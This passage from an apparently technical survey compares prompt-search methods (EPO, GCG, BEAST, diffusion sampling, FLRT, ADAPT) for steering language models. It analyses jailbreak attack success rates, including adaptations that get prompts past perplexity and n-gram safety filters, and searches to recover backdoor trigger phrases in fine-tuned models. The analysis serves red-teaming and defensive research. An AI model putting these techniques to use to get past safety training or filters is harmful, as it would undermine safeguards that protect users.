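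The rewriting adds little time. At the speeds reported in the paper, 150 rounds of EPO take about 158 seconds, while ten calls to LLaDA add 5.5 seconds and three calls to GPT-4o add about 20.

The table covers 102 latents in Gemma 2 2B and includes only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Activations are relative to the strongest example from a training corpus.

| Method | Average activation | Latents on which it beat EPO (95% interval) |
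|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% (47.4–66.3%) |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% (50.5–69.6%) |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% (1.3–12.2%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 3% (0–6.8%) |

Both versions improved slightly on EPO, and chance could explain EPO-Assist's lead. The fluency requirement was also loose. It allowed a cross-entropy of 9, which is a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues capped cross-entropy at 6 for prompts a third as long.

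GPT-4o did badly on its own even though, for this baseline, it received a published description of each latent along with the strongest examples. The description was sometimes misleading, as with a latent that mostly responds to the number "1". The cross-entropy range also excluded more than half its outputs, perhaps because they were too predictable, but including them raises its average only to 0.68. A language model's suggestions seem to need feedback from the score before they can compete with gradient search.

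The ranking depends on what the search maximises. When *ContextBench* used the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest activation on any token, EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on only 53.5% of latents, and EPO-Assist did about as well as EPO. GCG beat each of the three on 60% to 68% of latents.

The benchmark also includes short stories in which one sentence can be changed to make the model predict a different word later on. In one story, a hiker checks the forecast and packs extra water, and the model predicts that he will be "triumphant" at the summit. EPO made "injured" more likely by rewriting the sentence so that he "chose unsuitable gear". EPO-Assist beat EPO on 69% of the stories, even though GPT-4o was not given the target word. Its main contribution here seems to have been fluency, since it produced 1,597 outputs within the cross-entropy range, compared with EPO's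 374, and so had more chances to find a strong one. On average, its outputs in that range shifted the prediction slightly less than EPO's did.

A test with the smaller GPT-4o-mini supports this interpretation. It made larger changes to EPO's prompts for the sake of readability, which weakened their effect on the prediction. Yet the version with GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the time, because more of its outputs fell within the range. (The benchmark left EPO-Inpainting out of the main story comparison because the task gives no score for individual tokens, so the search can't tell which ones to freeze.)

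Better candidates can't make up for a score that doesn't guide the search. *ContextBench* fine-tuned models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a secret phrase appeared. EPO recovered a one-word phrase, "flower", in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered a two- or three-word phrase. *ContextBench* attributes this to the score, which may not rise until the whole phrase is in place. A language model could then help only if it happened to suggest the complete phrase in one go.

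### Drawing prompts that fit a response

If the search's goal is a particular response y, a model can in principle use that response to propose prompts. It would draw each prompt x from p(x | y), the distribution that Nando Tezoh and colleagues sampled with Metropolis–Hastings. In logarithms, Bayes' rule reads

log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) + constant.

The first term is higher for likely text, and the second is the usual score for producing y, so a proposal that samples from p(x | y) accounts for the whole objective. If a model can sample from p(x | y) directly, the samples are independent and no Markov chain has to mix.

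Suppose, for example, that only three prompts are possible and the desired response is "A lighthouse". The probabilities are invented.

| Prompt | Probability of prompt | Probability of response | Product | Probability of prompt given response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a building." | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 6% |
| "Name a building by the sea." | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 | 31% |
| "What guides ships at night?" | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 | 63% |

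It would take 69 draws from p(x) to have an even chance of seeing the third prompt, but a single draw from p(x | y) produces it more than half the time.

An ordinary left-to-right model can't easily propose a prompt for a known response, because it predicts what follows a text rather than what came before. One solution is the reverse model that Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained. Another is a diffusion model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, including a missing prompt before the response.

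*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) applies this idea to jailbreaks. A diffusion model wrote 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, without access to the models under test. An attack on a request succeeded if at least one prompt led to a reply that a judge model rated harmful. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests against three ordinary chat models, and on 98%, 100% and 88% against three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. GCG, which had access to each model, succeeded on 20%, 8% and 1% against those three versions. With 100 prompts per request, the diffusion model's attacks succeeded on 53% of requests against GPT-5.

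These rates are a poor guide to how often a single prompt works. If each draw succeeds with probability α, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)^N. With 2,000 draws, an α of 0.035% gives an even chance of at least one success. The judge's mistakes also add up over so many replies. If every reply were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would still count 86% of requests as successes. But an attack that scrambled the requests at random also had 2,000 attempts and reached only 6% and 2% on two of the specially trained models, so the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the result.

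The paper also reports a test of adding feedback from the target model. At each step, the diffusion model made several suggestions, and the search kept the one that made the target most likely to give the desired response. This worked no better than using the same computation for more draws without feedback. Success rates were already near 100%, which left little room for improvement, so feedback might still help on harder problems.

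### What the shortcut depends on

The diffusion model must fill in prompts well, and the usual training of chat models works against this. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning normally hides only the responses, so the model is never trained to recover a hidden prompt. When they asked the public chat version of LLaDA to fill in text before a mathematics question, it produced mostly end-of-text markers.

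They then used LLaDA to write parts of the instructions for a grading task, based on a few graded examples. With the public model, the grades had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with human grades. Fine-tuning with only the responses hidden raised this to 0.41, and hiding parts of the prompts as well raised it to 0.55. The usual fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's ability to fill in prompts without removing it. EPO-Inpainting used the same public chat model, so it might do better with one trained to fill in prompts.

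The jailbreak experiments fit this account, because diffusion models fine-tuned as chat assistants performed poorly there too. Among three models without that fine-tuning, success on the hardest targets rose with the amount of training text. But the model trained on the least text had also started out as a left-to-right model, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference.

Drawing a whole prompt correctly is also harder than predicting each missing token. Suppose the last two words of "flights to ___ ___" are equally likely to be "Hong Kong" or "Tel Aviv". A model that fills both blanks at once and independently will write "Hong Aviv" or "Tel Kong" half the time. Filling one blank first and then predicting the other avoids this. Xue, Li and Saha (2026), in *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models*, show that if the model fills one token at a time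 in an order set by a fixed rule, multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact probability that this procedure produces the result. That probability matches the true p(x | y) only if every prediction is exactly right, and with a real model it can change with the order. The searcher also has to decide how many blanks to provide, and Xue and colleagues found the right number hard to predict.

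Knowing the exact probabilities lets a searcher reweight the draws. Xue and colleagues did this on a harmless task, filling in answers that follow a pattern set by worked examples. They drew 64 answers, gave each a weight of exp(βR), and picked one at random in proportion to the weights. R measures how much more likely the examples make the answer. With four examples and β = 0.5, this raised LLaDA's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on a task that used made-up codes for positive and negative reviews, and by 2.9 points on naming film directors. A prompt search could use its own score as R, but reweighting can only choose among prompts already drawn.

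Finally, the model under test has to respond to prompts much as the diffusion model expects. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* makes this precise by comparing both models with a common reference distribution q. It measures the gaps by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let ε₁ be the gap between the diffusion model's prompts for the response y and the reference's, and ε₂ the largest gap between the target's responses to any prompt and the reference's. If prompts earn scores between 0 and 1, the chance that a single draw scores at least τ on the target satisfies

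α ≥ q(prompts scoring at least τ + ε₂ under the reference | y) − ε₁.

The threshold rises by ε₂ because the target may score a prompt that much lower than the reference does. Suppose 5% of the reference's prompts for y clear the higher threshold and ε₁ is 3%. Then α is at least 2%, and 100 draws include at least one success at least 87% of the time. If ε₁ is 5% or more, the bound doesn't guarantee any chance of success.

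Real models may well be in that second situation. Small differences in each token's probability accumulate over a long prompt, so two similar language models can still have a large total variation distance. Safety training also increases ε₂ by design, since it changes how the target responds to harmful requests. The paper acknowledges this and relies on the measured success rates as evidence that enough working prompts remain. It also cites later work in which training a target on prompts from a diffusion model substantially reduced the attack's success.

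The shortcut also needs a response to condition on. A search that targets an SAE latent has none, because its goal is an activation inside the model. EPO-Inpainting instead conditions on the tokens that already activate the latent, so another part of the search has to find those tokens first.

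## How much fluency the language model gives for free

When high-scoring text tends to be strange, selecting candidates by score loses some of the fluency gained by sampling them from a language model. For simple searches, there is a provable limit on how far selection can favour unlikely text.

### The best of N whole prompts

Best-of-N sampling can return a prompt x only if x is among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))^N. This is never more than N · p(x). The same limit holds for any group of prompts, with the group's total probability in place of p(x), so the best of N draws exceeds a given surprisal at most N times as often as a single draw does. In the five-token example, the fourth token has a probability of 4.9%, so the best of three draws returns it at most 14.7% of the time, whatever the score.

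BEAST scores 8,775 candidates in a full run. For a search that draws the same number of whole prompts, the limit is a factor of 8,775, or 9.1 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a slightly lower limit for the average. The KL divergence between the output of best-of-N and a single draw is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 8.1 nats here. The true divergence can be much lower, although earlier papers treated this formula as exact. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the search makes. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that the draws rarely repeat one, as is usual with long prompts.

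*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar limits for a family of divergences that put increasing weight on the outputs whose probability has grown most. The limit rises to ln N, the logarithm of the same factor of N, for the divergence that weights those outputs most heavily.

These results limit how much more often unlikely text appears, but they don't limit perplexity. Someone who makes thousands of draws will see plenty of text that a single draw would almost never produce. For long prompts, the divergence is close to 8.1 nats whatever the score measures, even if it rewards nonsense or has nothing to do with fluency.

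The effect on perplexity depends on how the score is related to cross-entropy. Suppose the two are jointly normal, and the cross-entropy of a model's 12-token prompts has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the figures for real text of that length. The table shows the average cross-entropy of the best-scoring of 8,775 draws under these assumptions.

| Correlation between score and cross-entropy | Average cross-entropy of the winner | Corresponding perplexity |
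|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 140 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 2,700 |

If a candidate's score is independent of its surprisal, the highest-scoring candidate is, on average, as fluent as any other draw from the language model. If likely text scores better, selection improves fluency. But if unlikely text scores better, even a modest correlation can more than triple the perplexity of the selected candidate.

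In the last row, the selected prompt is always the least likely of the 8,775. Its total surprisal is about 50 nats above average, far more than the 9.1 nats in the proof. The two numbers are consistent because, although each such prompt is extremely unlikely, there are so many that one usually turns up in 8,775 draws.

### Selecting after every token

BEAST selects after each token, which gives it many more chances to favour unlikely text. Consider first a version that draws with replacement, so that the same token can come up twice. The expected number of copies of a given first token in the beam is k₁ times its probability. Each copy then gets k₂ chances to draw the right second token, k₂ more for the third, and so on. If the search never discarded anything, the expected number of copies of a complete suffix x with L tokens would be

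k₁ × k₂^(L−1) × p(x).

Discarding suffixes can only lower this number, and the probability of finding at least one copy can't exceed the expected number of copies. The factor k₁ × k₂^(L−1) therefore replaces N. The table gives its logarithm for 40-token suffixes, next to the limit for the same number of whole prompts.

| k₁ | k₂ | Candidates scored | Limit, selecting every token (nats) | Limit, whole prompts (nats) |
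|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 351 | 44 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 1,911 | 78 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 15 | 8,775 | 108 | 9.1 |
| 75 | 3 | 8,775 | 47 | 9.1 |

At BEAST's usual setting of k₁ = k₂ = 15, the limit is 108 nats, or 2.7 per token. For the best of 8,775 whole prompts, it is 0.23 per token. The searches in the last two rows score the same number of candidates, but the limit is less than half as large for the one with fewer draws per suffix. This agrees with Sadasivan and colleagues' remark that k₂ controls the prompts' readability.

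Searches for SAE latents can have an even higher limit per token. Cardoso and colleagues ran BEAST on latents with k₁ = 128, k₂ = 32 and ten-token prompts. With independent draws, those settings would give a limit of 36 nats, or 3.6 per token, about the entire cross-entropy of ordinary short text.

These limits are worst cases, which a search approaches only if the best-scoring continuation is nearly always one of the least likely. But a search needs a high limit to find rare prompts quickly, because it has to favour unlikely text by a large factor. In the earlier example of six one-in-ten choices, selecting every token saved draws by raising the probability of each choice separately.

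This doesn't necessarily make frequent selection wasteful. Beirami and colleagues extend their KL limit to a method that generates text in blocks and selects after each one. They say the method generally reaches similar tradeoffs between score and divergence with a tenth as many samples. A searcher using it therefore reaches a similar tradeoff sooner, and has to decide when to stop.

### What drawing distinct tokens does

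The real BEAST draws k₂ distinct tokens, so no fixed factor limits how much it favours unlikely text.

Suppose the model is partway through the word "lighthouse", and the token that completes it has a probability of 99%. Fifteen independent draws would all pick that token 86% of the time, leaving the search with no alternative to consider.

Any fifteen distinct tokens include at least fourteen besides the completion, so each of the 100 other tokens has about a 14% chance of being tested, although the model gives it a probability of only 0.01%. This raises its chances by a factor of 1,400, whereas fifteen independent draws can raise them by a factor of 15 at most. If the completion had a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%, the factor would be 14,000.

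Because of this, BEAST can damage text even when the score has nothing to do with fluency. If all fifteen suffixes in the beam end in "light", the next round has 225 candidates, of which 15 finish the word and 210 break it. A random score would rank a broken word first 93% of the time, compared with 1% if the draws were independent.

The effect is smaller when the model is less certain. In the five-token example, using a noise score to choose among three independent draws leaves the average surprisal at 1.15 nats, the same as for a single draw. Using it to choose among three distinct tokens raises the average to 1.41 nats.

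Sadasivan and colleagues compare k₂ to the top-k setting in ordinary text generation, which restricts each draw to the k most likely tokens. This comparison overstates how well BEAST preserves fluency. Top-k generation draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so a token with a probability of 99% is chosen at least 99% of the time. BEAST uses the draw only to select which tokens to test, then chooses among them by score.

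Independent draws would restore the limit. Another option is to cut off the unlikely tail, as Cardoso and colleagues did when they limited swaps drawn from the model to the top 95% of the probability. That rule would leave the completion of "lighthouse" as the only candidate. Sadasivan and colleagues don't report testing either change.

The published examples contain garbled words, as one would expect. A suffix that BEAST added to a harmless question about a neighbourhood includes "restauracles", "anad" and "Thankls". Models also learn misspellings from the web, so some of these might have appeared anyway.

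### BEAST under a perplexity filter

Sadasivan and colleagues measured BEAST's fluency mainly with a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request. This is lenient, because the filter can never reject an unmodified request and one oddly worded request sets the threshold for all the others. They don't name the model they used to compute perplexity.

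The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna-7B without and with the filter.

| Method | One minute | Two minutes | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 89% → 70% | 96% → 70% | 98% → 70% |
| Gradient AutoDAN | 20% → 14% | 32% → 20% | 70% → 48% |
| Evolutionary AutoDAN | 10% → 6% | 24% → 18% | 100% → 100% |
| PAIR | 46% → 40% | 56% → 46% | 56% → 54% |

With no time limit, the filter removed 29% of BEAST's successes and 31% of the gradient AutoDAN's, even though the latter method explicitly rewards likely text. On this rough test, drawing candidates from the model seems to have kept the text about as predictable as that explicit reward did. The other two methods, which don't select text token by token, lost almost none of their successes.

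BEAST's filtered rate is oddly constant, at exactly 70% in all three columns. Sadasivan and colleagues found that k₁ = k₂ = 7 worked best against the filter, and the filtered figures may come from that setting. Such a run has 1,911 candidates and should take about 35 seconds, given that 8,775 candidates take 2.65 minutes. It would finish within the first minute, so a longer limit would change nothing. In that case, the drop from 98% to 70% reflects both the filter and the smaller search. If the figures instead come from the same runs as the unfiltered ones, the extra minutes produced only prompts that the filter rejected.

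Either way, the paper reports that as k₁ and k₂ rise together, the success rate consistently rises while readability, approximated by perplexity, falls. The limit for selecting every token fits this tradeoff, growing from 44 nats at k₁ = k₂ = 3 to 108 nats at k₁ = k₂ = 15.

Passing such a filter is weak evidence of fluency, because perplexity is based on an average over tokens. Suppose a request and its suffix have 55 tokens together. If a token with probability 0.01% breaks up the word "lighthouse", it adds 9.2 nats to the total negative log-probability but only 0.17 to the cross-entropy, which raises the perplexity by 18%, so a prompt can contain several broken words and still pass.

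Perplexity also depends on which text is averaged. Thompson and Sklar recommend measuring the whole prompt, because some earlier papers measured only the added text and so missed clashes between the request and the suffix. The request is usually ordinary English, though, so including it lowers the average and can make an unnatural suffix harder to detect. In their comparison of published attacks on Llama-2-7B, they list a perplexity above 100,000 for GCG and 769 for the gradient AutoDAN. For BEAST they write only "low" and give no number.

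Prompts that a model writes in one piece are more fluent. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, prompts sampled from a diffusion model had about the same perplexity as ordinary chat prompts, including a human-written set. One would expect this with so little selection, since even keeping the best of the 2,000 samples per request could favour unlikely prompts by a factor of at most 2,000, or 7.6 nats. Low perplexity alone doesn't establish that the prompts are meaningful, although the paper draws that conclusion.

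### Nonsense with low perplexity

In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar drew tokens from a language model and penalized cross-entropy under the attacked model. Perplexity fell, but many of the prompts were still nonsense. One had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B, well below the 40 or so typical of short pieces of real text.

A prompt can get a low perplexity through repetition, because a model that has read the same word several times assigns a high probability to reading it again. Suppose a prompt is the word "lighthouse" repeated 40 times, and each word is one token. If the first has a surprisal of 10 nats, the second 5 and the third 2, and each of the other 37 has a probability of 95%, the prompt has a perplexity of 1.6. *FLRT* sometimes repeated a single token dozens of times. It also found strange strings that no person would have written but that were likely under the attacked model.

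Thompson and Sklar wanted people or a language model to judge the prompts, but found this too expensive inside a search. They made two cheaper changes instead. The first was to average the cross-entropy over several models, since a strange string is less likely to have a low cross-entropy under two or three models at once.

The second was a penalty on repeated tokens. For each token that occurs n times in an M-token prompt, the search adds

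(C/M) × (n − 1)^1.5

to the loss. They usually set C to 1.8 times the weight on cross-entropy, so that a first repetition has to save at least 1.8 nats of surprisal to be worthwhile. Later repetitions cost more, and the tenth occurrence of a token has to save 7.9 nats. One drawback is that the penalty treats "the" like any other token, although ordinary English repeats it constantly.

Thompson and Sklar's best-known results used neither change. Those prompts succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2-7B with an average perplexity of 33, but they say the prompts often repeat tokens. They used both changes when searching for a single prompt that would work on many requests and three models. That prompt had a perplexity between 106 and 124 on the three models. The task was also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changes on perplexity, but the text with the lower perplexity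 is clearly not the more natural one.

On Llama 3 8B, which took no part in the search, the same prompt had a perplexity of 242. Llama 3's larger vocabulary may explain some of the gap, since its longer tokens are each harder to predict. The search may also have exploited errors particular to the judging models, even though there were three of them.

A prompt can also read well locally but make no sense as a whole. When Thompson and Sklar started long prompts from random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed and grew, each fairly natural on its own. The average cross-entropy per token barely reflects this. If a 60-token prompt switches language twice and each switch adds 12 nats, the average rises by only 0.4 nats. This problem involves neither repetition nor a misjudgement by one model, so the two changes above don't address it. Starting from an empty prompt, a short prompt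 or human-written text did help, which fits the earlier evidence from EPO and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler that the starting text strongly affects readability.

### Perplexity compared with judgements of fluency

The most direct recent evidence comes from a different task, making a model write about a chosen concept such as carrots. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to do this, including instructions in the prompt, further training, and steering, which changes the model's activations as it writes. One language model computed the perplexity of the output, and a larger one rated its fluency from 0 to 2.

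Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was zero. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The researchers themselves rated about 1,200 of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the same fluency score as the judge model 85% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62.

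Perplexity was an unreliable measure of fluency. Steering often made a model repeat one sentence about being a carrot, which is predictable and so has low perplexity, but isn't fluent. Further training produced more inventive prose that was fluent but had high perplexity because it was hard to predict, such as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

Perplexity is still useful for prompt search despite the zero correlation, because it picks out gibberish like GCG's, which has extremely high perplexity. If text reads badly at both extremes of perplexity and well in between, the rank correlation can be zero even though very high values are informative. Macocco and colleagues studied continuations of up to 100 tokens that weren't selected by score, so the exact figure probably doesn't apply to prompts found by search.

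The type-token ratio isn't a safe replacement either. It worked well here because repetition was the most common fault. A GCG prompt with no repeated words would get a perfect ratio. Together, the two measures would catch gibberish and repetition, but a prompt that drifts from English into French would probably pass both.

Human ratings of prompts from these searches are scarce. The closest evidence comes from volunteers who ranked MHA's edited sentences and put the version with the lowest perplexity last, but a person had written most of each sentence.

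To evaluate BEAST, Sadasivan and colleagues paid people to judge the models' replies but not to rate how natural the suffixes were. Their overview of attack methods lists BEAST's prompts as readable and GCG's as not, but on the rating form they asked people to disregard "the gibberish suffix at the end" of BEAST's prompt.

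## How much search power is lost

Limiting a search to a language model's predictions makes its prompts more fluent, but the search can miss good prompts in three ways. The model may give a good prompt so little probability that the search never draws it. A search that only appends tokens, like BEAST, can't go back and change an early choice. The search also draws tokens without using the score, so many draws may go to tokens that don't help. Each problem has a different remedy, so it matters which one hurts the search most.

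### Prompts the model almost never writes

Suppose a high-scoring prompt has ten tokens, each with a surprisal of 6 nats. The model gives each token a probability of e^−6, or about 1 in 403, and the whole prompt a probability of e^−60. Sampling whole prompts from the model would produce this one about once in 10²⁶ draws.

A search that detects each right token as soon as it is drawn needs far fewer draws. With 1,090 draws at each position, or 10,900 in total, it has an even chance of getting all ten tokens. But BEAST normally makes only 15 draws per suffix. Even if it always kept the right suffix, it would have about a 3.7% chance of drawing the right token at each step, and about 4 chances in 10¹⁵ of completing the prompt.

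Thompson and colleagues put the upper end of the range for real text at 6 nats per token. Even a typical ten-token prompt, at 3.7 nats per token, would turn up only once in 10¹⁶ draws. Sampling won't find a particular prompt, but it doesn't have to if many others score just as well.

The number of draws a search needs depends on the total probability of all the prompts that score well enough, which *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* calls α. If 10²² prompts score well enough and each has a surprisal of 60 nats, α is about 1 in 11,000, and roughly 7,900 draws give an even chance of finding one. There could be that many good prompts, since they would be only one in 10²³ of the ten-token strings that a 32,000-token vocabulary allows.

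The loss depends on the task. It should be severe for an SAE latent that responds to a single rare token, because every good prompt has to contain that token. If the model never assigns that token a probability above one in a million, a search that samples 40,000 tokens has at most a 4% chance of testing it.

Part of the loss may come from restricting the search to likely text, however it draws its candidates. If the best likely prompt scores lower than the best prompt of any kind, even a perfect search through likely text falls short. EPO's prompts for "dog" gained only a little from leaving the range of real text, which suggests that this gap can be modest. Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG on 50 mostly difficult SAE latents, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. The higher weights reduced activations across the whole set. They had considered that a penalty might help by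 steering the search away from dead ends full of gibberish, but the results went against this.

### Choices that can't be undone

With its usual settings, BEAST keeps 15 of 225 candidates in each round, so it can find a prompt only if the prompt's opening ranks in the top 7% every time, before the remaining tokens are added. If the opening of the best prompt has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it has a 39% chance of surviving all nine cuts in a ten-token search and a 1.6% chance of surviving all 39 in a forty-token search. By contrast, GCG can still change the first token in its last round.

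Keeping the request unchanged at the start of the prompt can also weaken the search. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* tested this by fixing the opening words and letting the diffusion model fill in the rest. This reduced the variety of the prompts and the success rate, partly because the model sometimes wrote a refusal straight after the fixed words. BEAST's jailbreak searches have the same restriction, since they only add a suffix to the request.

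A method can draw tokens from a model without either restriction. *FLRT* draws replacements from a model at any position, as do some of the Metropolis–Hastings samplers. A poor result for BEAST may therefore be due more to its fixed order of writing than to the tokens it draws.

### Draws that ignore the score

A gradient can direct a search towards useful tokens only if it predicts which swaps will help. When Cardoso and colleagues tested 64 gradient-ranked and 64 model-drawn swaps at each step of earlier GCG runs, the helpful gradient-ranked swaps were spread almost evenly over the shortlist. The runs included the most and least successful of GCG's six prompts for each latent.

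The even spread shows that the gradient ranks tokens poorly within the shortlist, but the gradient may still separate shortlisted tokens well from the rest of the vocabulary. The shortlist held only 1,024 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, so even its lowest-ranked tokens were in the top 0.4%.

Cardoso and colleagues also tried tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and in this test more of the improvements did come from tokens with better gradient ranks. Uniform draws test every rank about equally often, so common tokens can't distort the comparison as they can with model-drawn swaps. This is good evidence that the gradient is informative, though noisy, and it agrees with Saini and colleagues' finding that random swaps do worse than gradient-ranked ones.

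However, the ranks of the successful swaps don't show how often a draw from the gradient or from the model helps, which would be more useful for choosing between them.

Text that is likely under a language model can also help a search that isn't limited to such text. GCG appears to gain a 62% advantage from starting with model-written prompts. If that advantage is real, a search can avoid much of the loss in search power by starting from the model's text and moving away from it later, as ADAPT does.

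### Four searches on 486 latents

The most detailed comparison on a task other than jailbreaking is the benchmark that Cardoso and colleagues built for ADAPT. It covers 81 SAE latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from near the first layer to the last. The researchers chose latents that vary in how often they activate, how concentrated the activation is within a text, and how many different tokens trigger it. A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card.

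| Setting | GCG | BEAST | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 50 | 10 | 50 | 25, after beam search |
| Prompts kept | 6 | 128 | 6 | 10 or 20 |
| New candidates per prompt | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Tokens in the prompt | 10 | 10 | 8–15 | 10 |
| Share of gradient-ranked changes | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Highest fluency weight | none | none | 15 | 3 |

ADAPT's opening beam searches started from 5,000 single tokens, with a beam of 30 and 32 draws per prompt. The next table compares the methods in pairs, without regard to fluency. For each pair, it gives the share of latents on which the first method found a prompt with a higher activation than the second did.

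| Pair | Latents on which the first did better |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG's lead over BEAST is modest. Across 486 latents, the 95% interval for GCG's win rate is about 52% to 61%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but BEAST still won on more than two in five latents. BEAST and EPO were about even.

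GCG led in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. GCG's early lead may be because little computation separates a token from a latent in an early layer, which should make a linear estimate of the token's effect more accurate there. When Cardoso and colleagues counted a search as successful if its prompt ranked high among the 15 strongest examples from real text, many of the latents on which only GCG succeeded were in the early layers. GCG succeeded on very few latents where ADAPT failed.

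BEAST used more compute than GCG in this comparison. It tested about 40,000 candidates per run, while GCG tested about 9,600, assuming that GCG made 32 for each of its six prompts. BEAST's candidates were shorter on average because it builds them up from one token, but it still processed a little over twice as much text. GCG also made up to 50 gradient calculations for each prompt, which added about a tenth to its compute. BEAST still lost, which suggests that GCG's gradients were worth computing.

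GCG had two advantages besides the gradient. It worked on six independent prompts and reported the best, while BEAST had a single beam in which most suffixes could descend from the same few tokens. GCG could also revise earlier tokens, while each token BEAST added became the new last token, which determined the score. The 56.4% therefore reflects separate attempts and the ability to revise as well as the gradient.

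ADAPT's 84.0% win rate over BEAST is better evidence of the total loss. On at least that share of the latents, a search of about 80 seconds could find a better ten-token prompt than BEAST did. ADAPT draws on the same model's predictions, so the improvement must come from something it adds, such as gradients, insertions, revision or separate groups of prompts. The benchmark doesn't separate their contributions. It also covers only one small model, and ADAPT's developers ran it with ordinary default settings for the other methods.

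### A filter based on pairs of tokens

BEAST gets no credit for fluency in that benchmark. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared jailbreak searches whose prompts had to pass a fluency filter. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. The counts give the probability of a token w after a token u:

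P(w | u) = (number of times w follows u) / (number of times u occurs).

They also added one to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the data would not have a probability of zero. The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and computes the perplexity of its seven pairs,

(1/P(w₂ | w₁) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7).

The filter rejects a prompt if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of windows from real text stay below. It rejects the same prompts whichever model is the target.

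The researchers ran five attacks on 300 harmful requests against ten open chat models, all with a cautious system prompt. They then adapted each attack to consider only prompts that pass the filter. For example, GCG left tokens that failed the filter off its shortlist, and BEAST sampled again when a candidate failed. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Search | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
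|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| Evolutionary AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(For GCG without adaptation, the paper prints an average of 9%, but the rates it lists for the ten models average 1%.)

Nearly all of BEAST's successful prompts passed the filter without adaptation. Almost none of GCG's or random search's did, but both attacks recovered most of their success once they were adapted to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches through all tokens beat methods designed to produce fluent text, even under the same fluency constraint. This seems like a fair ranking of the attacks as people run them, but it is much weaker evidence about where a search should get its candidates.

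Random search replaces tokens at random and keeps a change if the loss falls, so its candidates come from neither a gradient nor a language model. Its 82% doesn't establish that gradients and language models are unnecessary, because the method also starts from a suffix prepared in advance, runs for up to 100,000 steps and gives the judge model up to ten prompts from each run. It also places the request inside a handwritten template, which BEAST and GCG don't do, and the results don't show how well it would do without one.

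GCG and BEAST are easier to compare because each adds a suffix to the plain request, but their budgets differed. GCG tried up to 256,000 candidates (500 rounds of 512), about 29 times BEAST's 8,775. This larger budget could account for much of the gap between GCG's 24% and BEAST's 10%. GCG also stopped early if its loss fell below 0.05, and random search stopped if the target token's probability passed 99%, while BEAST always wrote forty tokens.

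Low success rates in this study are also hard to interpret. The researchers labelled 2,000 replies by hand and found that the judge had marked 4% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. BEAST's measured success rate was 5% or less on four of the ten models. It reached 32% on Vicuna-13B, where Sadasivan and colleagues had reported 82% for one-minute runs, but they used different requests, five replies per prompt and a list of refusal phrases instead of a judge.

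### How strict the filter is

The filter's threshold is very lenient. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would assign every text a perplexity of 32,000, and the filter accepts windows with even higher perplexity. The filter also averages over each window, so a window can pass even if it contains a very unlikely pair. Suppose six of the seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the last pair never occurs in the data and has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The window's perplexity is about 3,700, less than a tenth of the limit.

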